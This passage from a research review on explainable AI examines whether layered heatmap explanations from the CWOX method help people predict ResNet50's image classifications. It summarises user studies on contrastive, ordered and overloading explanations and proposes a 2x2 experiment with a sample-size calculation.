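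Hase and Bansal's combined condition is more informative because they measured whether people predicted the model's output correctly. This "composite" condition showed people four explanations together: LIME, if-then rules, changes that would flip the output, and similar examples. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the output of a model of tabular data, and similar examples helped in the counterfactual test. The composite showed no clear benefit, although it included both methods. If the benefits simply added up, the composite should have matched its best part in every test. However, the four explanations were independent of one another, while the second stage of CWOX builds on the first.

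*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites a more favourable result from an earlier study of domain specialists. Several explanations in sequence improved their understanding of a model's incorrect predictions more than a single explanation did. The order was fixed, so the gain could have come from the sequence or just from the additional information.

### Contrast as an addition and as a replacement

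*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) compared a basic explanation with the same explanation plus a contrast. The study used tabular data and text explanations. One decision tree predicted whether a childcare centre would accept a child, and another predicted whether a customer would leave a telecommunications company.

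The basic explanation followed the tree's path to its prediction. The longer version also addressed what someone might have expected. For example, children who already have good childcare are more likely to be put on the waiting list than to get priority (54% versus 11%), but the tree had learned that those with average health whose parents have challenging jobs almost always get priority.

The table gives the results from 83 participants, each of whom judged several cases. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

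| | Childcare | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the version with a contrast | 112 | 117 |
| Preferred the basic version | 45 | 78 |
| Liked both or neither | 48 | 57 |
| "Helps me understand the AI's reasoning": with contrast | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| "Helps me understand the AI's reasoning": basic | 3.02 | 3.33 |

Overall, people preferred the contrast in both datasets, but their ratings of how well they understood rose significantly only in the childcare cases. There, the contrast raised ratings by 0.95 points when participants had not expected the tree's answer and by 0.41 when they had. With the telecommunications data, participants preferred the contrast only when the answer was unexpected. This suggests that people would value CWOX's contrasts most for surprising mistakes, such as ResNet50 labelling a padlock "necklace".

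The contrast also roughly doubled the explanation's average length, from 29 words to 60. Maruf and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the contrast's popularity, because some of the longer versions did no better than the basic one.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, appear to have found the opposite. Their 698 participants, all US residents, each read one of six written scenarios, such as a refused loan or a warning about heart disease, and ranked six text explanations. A "complete" explanation listed every cause of the decision. Three contrastive ones gave only the deciding causes and compared the case with another person's, the same person's past, or a hypothetical change.

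Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for understandability, trust and usefulness. But in the loan scenario, they preferred to hear what would have got the loan approved, or how an approved customer differed.

The two studies are compatible if people mostly want more information, because the decision-tree study added a contrast to a basic explanation, while the scenario study replaced most of the full account with contrasts. But the amount of information isn't the only factor. Another thorough explanation in the scenario study, which compared the person with a similar customer who got the same outcome, ranked second to last for trust and usefulness.

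Together, these results suggest that people would welcome an overall account alongside a contrast, but they don't show that having both would help people better predict a classifier's output. The "complete" explanation also differs from CWOX's first stage, which shows where the evidence for a cluster lies but doesn't list causes.

### Order and complementary explanations

Experiments that varied the order in which people saw information have mostly found small effects. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two studies with 713 participants in total, who gave feedback to correct an AI model. The order in which they saw the model's outputs had little effect on the quality of their feedback or on how much they agreed with the model. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people judged possible misinformation using two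 explanations, one of its content and one based on social information. The order of the explanations had no significant effect on whether people changed their minds.

Order may matter more for CWOX than in the misinformation study, where the explanations made sense on their own. Users can misread CWOX's second-stage heatmap for "cello" if they don't know that it compares "cello" only with "violin". *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) made a closer comparison, between three explanations presented one at a time and the same three presented together. It used methods common for tabular data, had only ten people in each condition, and focused on usability and satisfaction.

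The way an explanation is organised can greatly affect how well people understand it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested 122 people on explanations of recommendations. They answered 86.5% of the questions correctly when the organisation followed patterns in how each person had interpreted earlier explanations, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for three other ways of organising them. The gap was widest on questions that required combining pieces of information, with 83.6% correct compared with at most 64.8%. The questions tested whether people understood the explanation, but not whether they could predict what the system would do. The most effective organisation was also tailored to each person, whereas CWOX uses the same order for everyone.

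The best theoretical case for layers is that one explanation can correct a misunderstanding caused by another. In 2025, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, proposed rules for choosing such pairs. The second explanation should add something new, differ in its level of detail, and avoid repeating the first, but share enough context for people to connect the two. They express the balance between new and repeated information as

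$$\mathrm{IG}(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with the first. The gain is largest when nothing overlaps, but they recommend some overlap so that the pair makes sense together. They suggest estimating $H$ from features such as an explanation's length, so the formula is a guide to design and doesn't yet give a definite number for two heatmaps.

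CWOX fits these rules well when a cluster has several classes. Someone who sees only the second-stage heatmap for "cello" may wrongly conclude that ResNet50 ignores the instrument's neck, and the first-stage heatmap corrects this. By the same rules, a class alone in its cluster, such as "cowboy hat", probably doesn't need the second heatmap, which repeats much of the first.

Xuan and colleagues leave user studies of such pairs to future work. They also warn that a pair can be too complex.

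### Information overload

A two-stage explanation of the cello photograph has seven heatmaps, and each additional one takes effort to read. The 2025 survey describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants worked with explanations written as rules. Longer explanations and more new concepts made people slower and less satisfied.

Participants in the study of written scenarios similarly reported that the complete explanation made it harder to separate important information from unimportant information, but they still felt it helped them most in understanding the decision.

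Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied overload with images. Their 24 participants had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. Each tried 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, which used heatmaps, named concepts or sample image regions. Some were static and others were interactive:

- *Sliders* hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
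- *Pop-up labels* connected places in the photograph with the names of bird parts.
- *Editing menus* changed the bird, for example by giving it a blue wing, and updated the explanation.

Twelve participants said the sliders made explanations less overwhelming, and twelve found the editing menus overwhelming. The menus could produce 64 different birds, and changing one part of the bird could alter several parts of the explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by editing one part at a time and changing it back before trying another. But six participants used the edits to clear up confusion about a static explanation and then read it more accurately.

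In this small study, participants significantly preferred the pop-up labels to the static versions, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four kinds of presentation. Because the explanations were mock-ups, Panigrahi and colleagues could not test whether they helped people predict what a real classifier would do.

Their findings suggest that the CWOX interface could instead start with the two first-stage heatmaps and show the contrast between "cello" and "violin" only when the user clicks on that cluster. This would let people control the amount of detail, which is what they liked about the sliders and labels, without changing the explanation itself.

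A second experiment in the decision-tree study used this kind of sequence with tabular data on heart disease. The 89 participants read a basic explanation and then chose at least three follow-up questions. They often asked how to get the other prediction, whatever goal the researchers had given them. There was little demand for further layers. Participants went on to a fourth question in only 5% of cases, perhaps because they had learned enough or wanted to finish.

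### Do heatmaps help with practical tasks?

Adding a layer of heatmaps is more promising if heatmaps already help people. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, using photographs and participants with some machine-learning experience. The networks had to detect whether a photograph contained a bus or a train. In one task, participants judged which of two networks was better, both in general and for individual photographs. The worse network had learned from data that labelled cars, vans and trucks as the target. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a single network's answer.

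Some participants saw no heatmaps, some saw them only while studying 32 training examples, and others saw them throughout. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, from SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image), or from an artificial "oracle" designed to give strong hints about the answers.

| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
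| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no condition differed significantly from the one without heatmaps. The effect closest to significance was harmful, the fall to 48.9% with SmoothGrad.

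With 42 participants across seven conditions, or about six in each, the study was too small to rule out useful gains. In the blur task, six people give 72 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the study would need a true gain of about 21 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, before any correction. The oracle's 11-point gain could therefore be real or due to chance. Surprisingly, people given an explanation full of hints were still wrong about a third of the time.

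Participants also described the networks in their own words. In the blur task, the network's answer didn't change if it had found no bus or train in the original photograph. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, compared with only 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad and 33.3% of those with the oracle. Only the oracle in the other task made people's descriptions more accurate, although the abstract by Im and colleagues says that explanations did so. They suggest that people who concentrate on individual heatmaps can miss simple patterns. This is a particular risk for CWOX, which gives people several heatmaps to interpret for each photograph.

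Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of image explanation on a much larger sample, nearly 1,000 participants across their studies. They found that explanations increased trust even when the network was wrong, and didn't help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the studies' questions as a test of methods that compare an image with stored examples, partly because the questions hid numbers that those methods use. It also objects to asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. These objections have less force against the Grad-CAM result, which came from asking people to pick out the predicted class from four heatmaps.

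Image studies from 2026 mostly measure other things:

- *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted it.
- *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs containing at least two kinds of object and asked which one the model was focusing on.
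- *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked people to classify a picture from a heatmap and a partly hidden version of the photograph, which tests whether people can recognise the highlighted region.
- *SketchXplain* (2026) compared heatmaps with line drawings that explain how a network classifies faces and skin lesions, and tested how well people interpreted them under time pressure.

None of these studies seems to have tested whether people could predict how a network would respond to an altered photograph, so they don't overturn the disappointing results from the blur task.

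### A test of the layers themselves

To find out whether layering helps, researchers could show or hide each layer independently, with a separate group of participants for each combination.

| | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Without overview | No heatmaps | Second-stage heatmaps |
| With overview | First-stage heatmaps | Both |

Every group would see the photograph, the top classes with their probabilities, and the list of confusion clusters. If some groups didn't see the list, the overview might help only because it tells people which classes belong together. Both groups that see the second-stage heatmaps would see the same ones, including the mask from the first stage. The experiment would then test whether seeing the overview helps people, separately from its use in computing the heatmaps.

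Participants would study some examples, then see a new photograph with its explanation, alongside an edited copy in which something had been covered or replaced. They would predict which of the top classes ResNet50 would now rank first. Running ResNet50 on the edited copy would give the correct answer. Researchers should choose the edits without looking at the heatmaps, because edits based on a CWOX heatmap would favour CWOX. The top class should stay the same in about half the cases, so that always answering "no change" isn't a good strategy.

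Each question should also require both layers. If half the questions were about clusters and half about classes within a cluster, people with both layers could score higher because each layer helped with a different half. It would be better to ask, for example, which of the five classes would rank first if someone covered the bottom of the cello. The contrast helps people judge whether "violin" would rank above "cello", and the overview helps them judge whether either would still rank above the guitars.

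Suppose people get 60% right with no heatmaps, 65% with the overview and 75% with the contrast. If they get 80% with both, the benefits add up. A score of 85% would mean the layers reinforce each other, because the overview would add 10 points on top of the contrast but only 5 on its own. A score of 70% would suggest overload, because people would do worse with both layers than with the contrast alone.

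The most important comparison is between the contrast alone and both layers. If accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the number of independent answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.85\times0.15)}{(0.85-0.75)^2}\approx 247$$

or about 250. Answers from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of answers grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 12 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so each group needs about 525 answers from 44 people. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs 90 people.

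Showing that the layers reinforce each other would be much harder. In the example, the overview's benefit is only 5 points larger with the contrast than without it. Detecting that difference would take nearly 2,500 independent answers per group, about ten times as many. A first study should therefore focus on whether both layers together are better than the contrast alone.

A fifth group could see the contrast alongside first-stage heatmaps from an unrelated photograph. If those heatmaps made participants' predictions less accurate, the burden of extra material could be hiding some of the overview's benefit. Researchers should also record how long people take, since a small gain may not justify reading two more heatmaps for every picture. They could also ask participants which version they prefer and how well they think they understand ResNet50, then compare those ratings with the participants'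 predictions.

Replacing participants with language models would be cheap but risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A model that can already recognize cellos and violins could predict many of ResNet50's answers without using the heatmaps, and would then score about the same in all four groups.
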